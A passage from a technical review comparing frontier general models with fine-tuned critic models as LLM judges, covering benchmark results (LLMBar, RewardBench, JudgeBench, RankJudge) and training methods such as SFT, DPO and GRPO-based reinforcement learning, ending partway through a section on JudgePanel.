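Supporters of frontier judges think training a separate critic is unnecessary. In their view, judging a response draws on the same general abilities as writing one, such as understanding the instruction and noticing mistakes, so the best general model should also be the best judge. A user can change the criterion or the format by rewriting the prompt, and gets a better judge whenever a developer releases a better model.

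Models that write better tend to judge better. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models as writers and as judges. The writing ranking was based on GPT-4o's comparisons of each model's responses with those of an older GPT-4. The judging ranking was based on each model's agreement with GPT-4o on pairs of responses that GPT-4o had already judged. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical instructions, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are more open-ended.

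Both rankings used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, so a model that resembles GPT-4o would do well in both. Liu and colleagues also discarded more than half of the pairs because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order was switched. The correlation was much lower with those pairs included. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found a similar link, which raises the question of what causes it. Writing and judging may need the same knowledge of the task, or stronger models may do better at most things. Either explanation would favour the strongest general model as a judge.

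### Prompting the judge

A prompt for pairwise ranking can be as short as this one:

> Below are an instruction and two responses. Decide which response follows the instruction better. Doing exactly what the instruction asks matters more than tone, length or detail. Ignore the order of the responses. Explain your choice in two sentences, then write "A" or "B" on the last line.
>
> Instruction: Calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4.
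>
> Response A: 96
>
> Response B: The surface area of a cube is 6s², where s is the length of a side.

Response A should win because Response B gives a formula but never calculates the number. A program fills in the instruction and the responses, sends the prompt twice, once with each response first, and reads the last line of each reply. To judge safety instead, the user rewrites the second and third sentences of the prompt. For direct assessment, the user removes one response and asks for a score.

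The cube example is shortened from LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs that tests whether judges notice when a response fails to follow its instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced the set in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They kept only pairs with an objectively better response, and two experts agreed on which response was better in 94% of a sample. In 319 of the pairs, the worse response looks better on the surface.

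The largest group of these, the 134 pairs of the Neighbor set, uses responses to the wrong question. For each instruction, Zeng and colleagues looked in the same dataset for a similar one that needed a different answer. For the cube, this neighbour asked how to calculate the surface area in general. A weak 7B model answered the original instruction, and the dataset's own, usually more polished, answer to the neighbour became the worse response. Four judges based on ChatGPT then compared each pair in both orders, and the pair was discarded if most of the eight verdicts were right. Zeng and colleagues checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected the weak model's area for the cube from 144 to 96. Guessing scores 50% on the Neighbor set, and a judge that favours the more polished response scores lower.

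With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 64.2% of the Neighbor pairs. Adding a few rules, such as putting instruction-following before other qualities, raised this to 78.7%. Accuracy reached 85.4% when GPT-4 also wrote its own answer for comparison and a short list of questions to check. For an instruction to give three tips for staying healthy, one question was whether the response gave exactly three. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before its verdict, as the example prompt does, lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 75.0%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the explanations were often biased towards the more polished response.

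The best prompt raised ChatGPT's score from 17.9% to 38.1%. GPT-4 gained about as many points, so the prompt did not close the gap between the two models.

### Four fine-tuned judges on each other's tests

The main evidence that fine-tuned judges lack this flexibility comes from Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They tested four judges that other teams had fine-tuned from open models in 2023, running each on the others' test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two responses, Prometheus to score one, and Auto-J to do both. The table gives the percentage of labels each judge matched, except in the last column, which gives the correlation with the labels.

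| Judge | JudgeLM test (GPT-4 labels) | PandaLM test (human labels) | Auto-J test (human labels) | Prometheus test, new rubrics (GPT-4 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.743 |
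| DeepSeek-V3, untuned | 79.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 0.741 |

Of the four fine-tuned judges, Prometheus did worst on tests other than its own. Much of this was due to the format. When Huang and colleagues had it score the two responses separately instead of choosing between them, its agreement with the labels on JudgeLM's test rose to 54.2%, still far below GPT-4's. On multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench, which none of the four had trained on, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

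GPT-4 supplied the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests. This may have helped it on JudgeLM's test, but did not help on Prometheus's, where the labels are GPT-4's target scores. People labelled the PandaLM and Auto-J tests, and GPT-4 still beat the PandaLM judge by 6.8 points and the Auto-J judge by 3.3 points on their own tests.

Auto-J weakens the argument that fine-tuned judges don't generalise. It did better than PandaLM on PandaLM's own test and came within five points of JudgeLM on JudgeLM's. It was larger than those two models, and its training covered both formats and a mixture of preference datasets. DeepSeek-V3, an untuned open judge, matched GPT-4 on three of the four tests, so the advantage seems to come from general ability rather than from being proprietary.

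### Other criteria and other prompts

On LLMBar's Neighbor set, GPT-4 chose the right response in 64.2% of pairs. Prometheus 7B did so in 22.4%, and the other three fine-tuned judges in between 16.5% and 23.1%. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges are biased towards superficial quality.

The bias is real, but these results don't show that fine-tuning caused it. Zeng and colleagues had found that Llama-2-Chat 70B, a much larger model without judge training, scored only 19.0% on the same pairs with a plain prompt. Huang and colleagues also had Prometheus compare two responses directly, which it had not been trained to do. When Zeng and colleagues had the 13B version score each response separately, it reached 45.5%, and 54.9% with a reference answer from GPT-4. Those figures include half credit for the many ties. When Prometheus gave the two responses different scores, it was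 right about 42% of the time without a reference and 59% with one.

GPT-4's score is also open to question. Huang and colleagues report it for the November 2023 version, but all five of their LLMBar figures for GPT-4 are identical to those Zeng and colleagues had published for the June version with the plainest prompt. The better prompts would have made GPT-4's lead considerably larger.

Huang and colleagues then tested the judges on single criteria. HaluEval tests whether a judge can tell when a text contains made-up information. Prometheus 7B was right on 47.9% of the question-answering items, 44.5% of the summaries and 51.0% of the dialogues, which is close to chance. GPT-4 was right on 72.5%, 72.0% and 84.5%. On ToxicChat, which tests for toxic content, Prometheus scored 77.1% and GPT-4 94.5%. On SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two responses, GPT-4 scored 98.8% and Auto-J,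 the best of the fine-tuned judges, scored 86.9%.

Prometheus did slightly better on all four of these sets with its original prompt than with a rubric about factuality or toxicity, even though it was built to follow custom rubrics. Huang and colleagues infer that Prometheus and Auto-J had lost their general ability to understand instructions. A large exception in their own table is that a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench from 71.8% to 86.9%.

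Huang and colleagues write that asking for reasoning before a verdict and putting solved examples in the prompt both improved the proprietary models by a large margin, but this is not true of GPT-4. On PandaLM's test, asking for reasoning improved GPT-3.5 by 5.6 points but GPT-4 by only 1.3, and adding solved examples cut GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 64.9%. JudgeLM and PandaLM still answered in their usual format when asked to reason first, and solved examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on the same test from 68.2% to 41.1%.

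### Does a fine-tuned judge become a classifier?

Huang and colleagues attribute all these failures to fine-tuning on one task with one prompt template. They argue that this turns a general model into a task-specific classifier, which sorts inputs by the patterns in its training data and can no longer follow new instructions.

To support this, they trained three models on each of the four judges' datasets. The first was Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a new layer that returned only a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller than Vicuna and doesn't generate text.

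| Model trained on the judge's data | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test, new rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing its verdict | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.815 |
| Vicuna, as a classifier | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa, as a classifier | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.813 |

Vicuna's ability to write added almost nothing, since DeBERTa did about as well on every test except Auto-J's, where many inputs may have been too long for it. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues retrained JudgeLM to give its reasoning before its scores, and its accuracy on its own test went from 82.7% to 82.3%. With reasoning written by OpenAI's o1-preview, a much stronger model, accuracy fell to 78.0%. By contrast, Kim and colleagues had found that Prometheus did much worse when they removed the written feedback from its training.

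The three models also gave very similar verdicts. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with one another at 0.95 or more, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. Each model's scores correlated with the labels at less than 0.85, so either the models shared many of their errors, or the labels were noisy and their scores reflected the same underlying quality. The low correlation with GPT-4 makes it more likely that the models shared errors because they relied on the same cues from their training data.

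DeBERTa, a small model that can't generate text, gets 81% on JudgeLM's test, so a high score there doesn't demonstrate general skill at judging. This result is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning does to a language model. Huang and colleagues report no results for DeBERTa on LLMBar or the factuality sets, so the fine-tuned language models may still have generalised better than a true classifier would, as Auto-J's results on other judges' tests suggest.

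The diagnosis also rests on judges from 2023, three of which had learned a single format. Huang and colleagues accept that more training data might fix some of the problems, but argue that it will always leave out new tasks. Developers have since trained judges on broader data and with other methods, and some of these judges do much better on LLMBar. *VERA* (2026), a method for periodically updating a judge, averages 65.0% on LLMBar's four adversarial sets with an 8B judge and 70.2% with a 14B one. Both scores are well above chance but below GPT-4's 2023 averages of 73.1% with a plain prompt and 82.8% with the best one.

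### RankJudge

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) compared 21 newer general models as judges of whole conversations. It left out models with judge-specific training, so it tests whether the best general models make the best judges, but not whether a frontier judge beats a modern critic.

Each item is a pair of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document, which may be a machine learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. In one conversation, the assistant makes one mistake, in one turn. The mistake is one of seven types, such as contradicting an earlier turn, forgetting an instruction or giving a reply so muddled that the answer is hard to find. In the other conversation, the assistant faces the same difficulty but avoids the mistake. For example, if the planned mistake is inventing an answer, the user in both conversations asks about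 something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant makes something up in the first but says it doesn't know in the second.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 planned and wrote the conversations. It then checked that each plan made sense, that the mistake appeared in the right turn and nowhere else, and that the document supported every other claim. Of 1,200 planned pairs, 821 passed. Tang and colleagues removed pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, since these can't be used to tell which judge is better. They also removed 17 pairs that people had found faulty or ambiguous. Removing the hardest 5% of the rest, where labelling problems were most common, left 652 pairs.

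The judge has to name the better conversation, the turn with the mistake and the type of mistake, and gets credit only if all three are right. This makes a lucky guess unlikely. Tang and colleagues then apply the Bradley–Terry model, treating each attempt as a match between a judge and a pair. They fit the judges' strengths and the pairs' difficulties at once and convert them to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. For a judge rated R_j and a pair rated R_q, the model gives

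P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_q − R_j)/400))

A judge rated 400 points above a pair has 10 to 1 odds of judging it correctly. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a pair rated 1500.

| Judge | Rank of 21 | Elo | Chance of being right on a pair rated 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro | 1 | 1959 | 93% |
| gpt-5.5 | 2 | 1867 | 89% |
| kimi-k2.6 (open) | 4 | 1713 | 77% |
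| sonnet-4.6 | 5 | 1706 | 77% |
| opus-4.7 | 11 | 1510 | 51% |
| haiku-4.5 | 12 | 1505 | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 21 | 762 | 1% |

Most of the top judges are proprietary, though Kimi K2.6 and Google's open Gemma 4 31B beat several proprietary models. The weakest judges often labeled a mistake as evasion, regardless of its actual type.

Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's flagship model at the time, surprisingly finished below the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and level with the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt four times to address its usual errors, adding decision rules, requests for more reasoning and hints about confusing categories. None of the new prompts made it as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or its own predecessor, Opus 4.6. They conclude that being good at generating text does not directly make a model good at judging it, and that switching judges works better than adjusting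 prompts.

Tang and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.7 reasoned too little because it could decide for itself how much to reason. It used an average of 549 tokens per pair, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 1,723. If so, the weakness may come from the default settings, which they kept for every model, and a higher reasoning setting might fix it. The failure of their prompts is also less general than they suggest, because Zeng and colleagues gained 21 points on the Neighbor set by improving a very bare prompt, whereas the default RankJudge prompt already defined every type of mistake.

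The ranking also depends on which model wrote the conversations. When Tang and colleagues tested the judges on a smaller set written by Opus 4.7, Opus 4.7 rose from 11th place to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. Opus 4.7's low rank therefore applies to conversations written by another model, which are what a judge usually has to grade. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro again agreed with people more closely overall than Opus 4.7 did, though on only 30 questions.

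### Frontier judges later in 2026

Much of the evidence on newer models comes from researchers who checked a judge against human labels before relying on it. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and a human annotator labelled statements by whether they were faithful to a source. They agreed on 85.0% of labels, but kappa was 0.685, because they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance, given how often each of them used each label.

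Other judges from the summer of 2026 did as well or better on different tasks. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol matched human labels on 90% to 93% of answers, with kappa between 0.82 and 0.88. It also ranked the four tested models in the same order as the human annotators. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached a weighted kappa of 0.755 on 108 held-out examples, where weighted kappa treats near misses as smaller errors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower, but the difference is too small to show which judge is better with so few examples.

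General models have become much better judges over several years. *VERA* lists a published JudgeBench score of 64.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model of 2024, which is about 29 points below Kimi-K3's score in 2026. But a new release is not always an improvement, as Opus 4.7 showed. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (November 2026) has another example, in which GPT-6 Luna had an agreement score of 0.58 and the older GPT-5.6 Luna had 0.59. Gemini 3.8 Flash led with 0.60, and the best of the specialised "decision models" reached 0.52. The reference verdicts came from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the scores measure agreement with other frontier models and not with people.

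No single model is the best judge for every purpose. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models rated the sentiment of sentences, five different models came first depending on the prompt and the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three on seven-point scales but no better than eighth on a scale from 0 to 100.

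The same ten models also checked answers to 600 very hard questions, this time with the correct answers provided, and were right 96.5% of the time on average. This somewhat overstates their accuracy, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of the labels from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.6 Terra erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones. Prompts again made a difference, with wrong acceptances making up 81.3% of all errors under the shortest prompt but only 52.4% under the longest.

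The direction of a judge's errors can matter more than a small difference in agreement. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) chose GPT-5.4 as its judge even though Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed more closely with legal experts, with a kappa of 0.726 against 0.715. Gemini wrongly failed items more than three times as often as it wrongly passed them, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. A response had to pass every item in its rubric, so a judge that was a little too strict on each item would have failed many good responses.

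## The reply from newer critics trained with preferences and reinforcement learning

Most of the fine-tuned judges that Huang and colleagues tested had learned a single format by copying the verdicts of OpenAI's models. Developers of newer critics agree that those judges were narrow, but they blame the training rather than specialisation itself. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) complain in *CompassJudger-2* that many earlier judge models work only with particular prompts. Developers usually address this with more varied data and training that rewards a judge for reaching the right verdict rather than for imitating its teacher model.

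By 2025, critics trained with preferences and reinforcement learning were beating GPT-4o on several tests, but their lead over general-purpose open reasoning models was much smaller.

### Three ways to learn from one labelled pair

The cube question from LLMBar shows how the methods differ. Response A ("96") carries the label "better", and Response B gives only the formula. Suppose a judge tries the pair twice and writes these two judgments:

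> Judgment 1: The instruction requires a number. The answer is 6 × 4² = 96, so Response A is right, and Response B never calculates it. Verdict: A.
>
> Judgment 2: Response B gives the formula and explains what s means, which helps more than a bare number. Verdict: B.

SFT uses only the first. It lowers the loss

L_SFT = −log π(j⁺ | x)

where x is the instruction with both responses, j⁺ is the correct judgment, and π(j⁺ | x) is the probability that the judge writes it. The explanation in j⁺ has to come from somewhere. For Prometheus it came from GPT-4. A cheaper source is rejection sampling, in which the developer has a model judge each pair several times and keeps the judgments that end in the right verdict. Either way, SFT never shows the judge that Judgment 2 is a mistake.

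Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both judgments. Its loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log(π(j⁺|x) / π_ref(j⁺|x)) − log(π(j⁻|x) / π_ref(j⁻|x)) ] )

Here j⁻ is the incorrect judgment, π_ref is a frozen copy of the judge from before training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β sets how far the judge can move from the frozen copy. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of Judgment 1 and halves that of Judgment 2, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

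RL with verifiable rewards needs neither judgment in advance, only the label. The judge writes its own judgments, and a program checks the verdict at the end of each:

R(j) = 1 if the verdict in j matches the label, and 0 otherwise

Most of the critics below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several judgments of the same pair. If the judge writes four judgments and only one correctly picks A, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts their mean (0.25) and divides by their standard deviation (0.43), which gives the right judgment a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right judgment more likely and the others less likely. If all four are right, every value is zero and the pair adds nothing to training.

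Developers can combine these methods or choose between them. *Think-J* (Huang, He and Zhou, 2026) first teaches a model some judging skill with a small set of curated data, then improves its reasoning either offline, with ready-made good and bad examples, or online, with a rule-based reward.

In their basic form, all three methods check only the verdict, not the explanation. When A is the right choice, a judgment that picks it because "shorter answers are better" counts as correct, just like one that picks A after doing the arithmetic.

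### Pairs with a known answer

Paying people to label pairs is expensive. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), from a team at Meta, avoids this by generating pairs whose better response is already known. An LLM slightly alters an instruction and answers the altered version, and that answer becomes the worse response to the original. For the cube, the altered instruction might ask for the volume, so "64" would be the worse response. The judge compares such pairs and trains on its correct judgments, then the improved judge repeats the process. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench without human labels.

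Skywork-Critic, also from 2024, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained with SFT. It beat GPT-4o on RewardBench, 93.3% to 86.7%, but lost to it on RMB, another benchmark of preference pairs, 65.5% to 73.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that it scored 50.7% on JudgeBench, below untuned Qwen2.5-32B's 59.8%. They think many models have overfitted to RewardBench, which has old data and few kinds of task. Skywork-Critic's results are consistent with that view and with the criticism that fine-tuned judges are narrow.

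*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses RL to train Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B as judges on 22,000 purpose-built response pairs. For 17,000 of these, based on real users' requests, the worse response was generated from an altered version of the request. The other 5,000 are for maths problems, and the worse response reaches a wrong final answer. The basic reward is the 1 or 0 described above.

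They also tried to make the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses. On JudgeBench, the untuned 8B model had a consistent accuracy of 32.3%. Training with RL raised this to 36.6% when each pair appeared in one order, and to 42.0% when it appeared in both. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders raised it to 45.4%.

Changing the format brought a larger improvement. Whitehouse and colleagues trained another 8B judge to score each response separately from 0 to 10, with a reward of 1 if the better response got the higher score. The order of the responses can't affect this judge's scores, and it reached 57.7%. Even the untuned 8B model reached 46.3% when it scored the responses separately, slightly more than the best critic trained to compare them. At 70B, both formats reached 60.0%.

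One of their experiments also roughly shows how much chance affects such results. They added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. This should change nothing in standard GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, giving the same values as before. Yet the 8B critic's JudgeBench score rose from 42.0% to 44.9%, and its score on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs with several constraints each, fell from 48.3% to 42.0%. If they used the standard form, these shifts are noise, and a difference of a few points between two critics on small tests means little.

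### Imitation and reinforcement on the same data

The best evidence that the training method matters comes from studies that keep the data fixed. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on the 100,000 GPT-4-labelled examples behind JudgeLM, one of the narrow judges of 2023, and compared SFT with RL alone. Its reward is more detailed than J1's. The judge scores both responses from 1 to 10, and gets 2 points for ranking them correctly or loses 1.5 for ranking them incorrectly. It can also get up to 1 point if its scores are close to GPT-4's, 0.2 if the gap between them is at least as wide as GPT-4's, and 1 for using the required format.

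| Judge | JudgeLM test (GPT-4 labels) | PandaLM test (human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untuned | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RL (JudgeLRM) | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL (JudgeLRM) | 83.7% | 78.3% |

On the in-domain test, RL was at most two points better than SFT. On PandaLM's test, which has different labels, it was about seven points better at 3B and five at 7B. One would expect this pattern if SFT had taught the models to imitate GPT-4's verdicts and RL had taught them something more general.

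The same table in *JudgeLRM* gives GPT-4 a score of 66.5% on PandaLM's test, but that score comes from an early version of GPT-4. Huang and colleagues found that the November 2023 version scored 75.8%, which reduces the 7B critic's lead from about 12 points to between two and three.

In *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the 7B JudgeLRM critic scored lower than untuned Qwen2.5-7B on three of four newer benchmarks, including JudgeBench (55.8% against 57.7%) and RewardBench (76.3% against 78.8%). RL on 2023 data in one format had made it a better judge on similar tests, but had not improved its judging in general.

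J1, trained with RL, can be compared with EvalPlanner, an earlier critic trained on the same 22,000 pairs through two rounds of DPO. At 70B, J1 scored 60.0% on JudgeBench and 69.3% on FollowBenchEval, compared with EvalPlanner's 56.6% and 65.4%, but EvalPlanner led by half a point on RewardBench. At 8B, J1 led by 12 points on JudgeBench. RL looks better than DPO here, though the 70B margins are no larger than the shifts in the 8B critic's scores that may have been due to chance.

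In *RM-R1*, a study of how to train judges that reason, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether training on the teacher's explanations helps. They gave o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet the label for each of about 8,700 pairs, asked for a detailed justification, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on these justifications with SFT. They then trained it with RL on a larger set of chat, code and maths pairs.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
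|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on verdicts only, about 9,000 pairs | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| SFT on explanations and verdicts, same pairs | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |
| SFT on verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| SFT on explanations, then RL, all pairs | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

The training method hardly matters on RewardBench. On RMB, adding more pairs to verdict-only training made the judge slightly worse, while adding explanations to the original 9,000 pairs improved it by five points. RL then added one more point. Copying a teacher is therefore not always harmful, since training on good explanations transferred well to a new benchmark even though training on bare verdicts did not. However, RM-R1 depends on frontier models for those explanations, as Prometheus did. RL can largely do without them, since on RewardBench RL alone raised the same base model from 85.8% to 90.8% when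 the prompt asked for the same steps.

Those steps depend on the task, which RM-R1 first labels as chat or reasoning. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself before reading the answers, and for chat, it writes a weighted rubric. To compare two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. A version trained by RL alone had chosen the longer bare list for its range of symptoms. RM-R1 chose the other response, partly because the bare list included "vision loss", which RM-R1 judged untypical of the disease. Chen, Li and colleagues present this as a judgment based on facts. The rubric was sensible, but that reason is doubtful because sickle-cell disease can damage blood vessels in the eye and impair sight.

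### Results against frontier judges

The 32B RM-R1 averaged 81.2% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 77.7% for GPT-4o, 73.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on RMB. The three proprietary models were frontier judges of 2024, and none of them reasons at length before answering unless prompted to.

J1 has been compared with stronger models. For a conference poster on *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on Qwen3-32B, an open model that already reasons before it answers, and trained it both to compare responses and to score each one separately. The table compares the results with those of o3 and DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model. PPE combines human votes from Chatbot Arena with pairs that have a checkable answer.

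| Judge | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, untuned | 65.8 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 64.3 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 69.6 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 66.5 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 77.3 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 71.8 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 78.4 |
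| OpenAI o3 | 72.1 | 86.4 | 86.1 | 75.7 | 66.8 | 77.4 |

J1-Qwen-32B has the highest mean, about three points above o3. J1's RewardBench scores are somewhat inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark in 2025 to choose which version of each critic to keep. Without RewardBench, J1-Qwen still has the higher mean, at 77.7 to o3's 75.2. So an open critic with 32 billion parameters matched or beat a leading proprietary model of 2025 on most of these tests. No Prometheus model had done that against GPT-4 outside Prometheus's own data.

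The table gives weaker support for judge training itself. Training on the same 22,000 pairs added 10.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B, which did not reason at length by default, but only 3.5 points for Qwen3-32B, which did. Even untuned, Qwen3-32B beat J1-Llama-70B, a trained critic twice its size, and matched o3. On JudgeBench, training Qwen3-32B added 0.6 points, and o3 stayed well ahead. Much of what RL taught the Llama judge may have been to work through a problem, which newer general models already do.

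The training also did little for questions of taste. RL raised Llama-3.3-70B's agreement with the human votes in PPE from 65.9% to 66.3%, while its accuracy on the pairs with checkable answers rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. GPT-4o matched 67.1% of the human votes and DeepSeek-R1 68.0%. Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1 beats DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without a checkable answer, but they base this on the chat and safety parts of RewardBench, and DeepSeek-R1 did better on the human votes.

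In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) improved their critic by having it judge the same responses many times. The critic, DeepSeek-GRM, is built on Google's Gemma-2-27B and was trained with rejection sampling, then RL. It writes its own principles for each question, criticises the responses in light of them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. With a single judgment, it averaged 69.9% over four sets of tests, below GPT-4o's 71.3%. Adding up the scores from 32 separate judgments raised the average to 71.0%, still short of GPT-4o. Using a second model to discard the less reliable half of the judgments raised it to 72.8%. With this filtering, 8 judgments were enough to pass GPT-4o, at 72.0%.

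Two other critics from 2025 used the same approach. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B judge in *J4R* with a form of RL designed to make it less sensitive to the order of the responses, and report that it outperforms GPT-4o by 6.7% on reasoning tests. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge to write and run code to check a response. With 8B parameters, the judge reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's score on RewardBench 2.

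### Keeping the ability to follow instructions

Huang and colleagues' most serious charge was that fine-tuning damages a judge's general ability to understand instructions. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by giving judges ordinary tests as well as judging tests. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, untuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.2%. RISE-Judge, which another team built from the same 7B model using DPO, scored only 44.2%, but CompassJudger-2, also built from that model, scored 74.5%.

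Its training data had four parts. Zhang and colleagues took public judging data and had Qwen2.5-72B replace the older verdicts, many of them by ChatGPT, keeping only new verdicts that matched the human labels. They rewrote prompts so that the judge would see many templates. They added newly made pairs on factual knowledge and writing style, and also ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with judging. The loss is SFT on correct judgments plus a term for the verdict itself:

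max(0, γ − log π(right verdict) + log π(wrong verdict))

This term widens the gap between the two verdicts until the correct one leads by the margin γ. It uses the idea of a verifiable reward, but the judge learns from judgments another model has already written rather than from its own attempts.

Training on ordinary instruction data mainly preserved CompassJudger-2's general ability and made little difference to its judging. It mattered more for DeepSeek-GRM, whose average score after the first stage of training fell from 68.8% to 63.3% without it. This was the largest drop from any single change that Liu, Wang and colleagues tried.

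CompassJudger-2 7B averaged 72.1% over four judging benchmarks, about the same as the much larger untuned models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which both averaged 71.9%. Its base model averaged 57.3%. Most of that gain came from JudgeBench, where the score rose from 23.2% to 63.1%. Qian and colleagues, who left out replies that a program couldn't read, got 57.7% for the base model and 63.4% for the critic. Some of the 40-point gain may therefore come from replies that are easier for a program to read rather than from better judgment. At 32B, where the base model was stronger, training raised the average by only 2.5 points.

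Zhang and colleagues also tested how the critic reacts to a changed prompt by adding a sentence saying that users prefer the more detailed response when both are correct. RISE-Judge 32B lost 10.7 points on the hard chat questions in RewardBench, and CompassJudger-2's score changed less. They count the smaller change as robustness, which is fair when one response is plainly wrong. But a judge that ignored the added sentence would look equally robust, and fine-tuned judges have been criticized for ignoring new criteria. A test in which the new criterion should change the verdict would show whether a judge is robust or just ignoring the criterion.

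### JudgePanel and the 70B critics

*JudgePanel*, which appeared in August 2026, trains one small judge to write out a discussion among several judges. Qian and colleagues at Amazon gave a panel of strong models 20,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena with human labels. Each panel member judged alone. If they disagreed, they read one another's arguments and could change their verdicts, and a final judge decided any case still in dispute. In one example, the question was how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours, and both responses said 16 hours. One panel member preferred the clearer response, another pointed out that 20 shirts drying side by side would still take 4 hours, and the panel settled on a tie.

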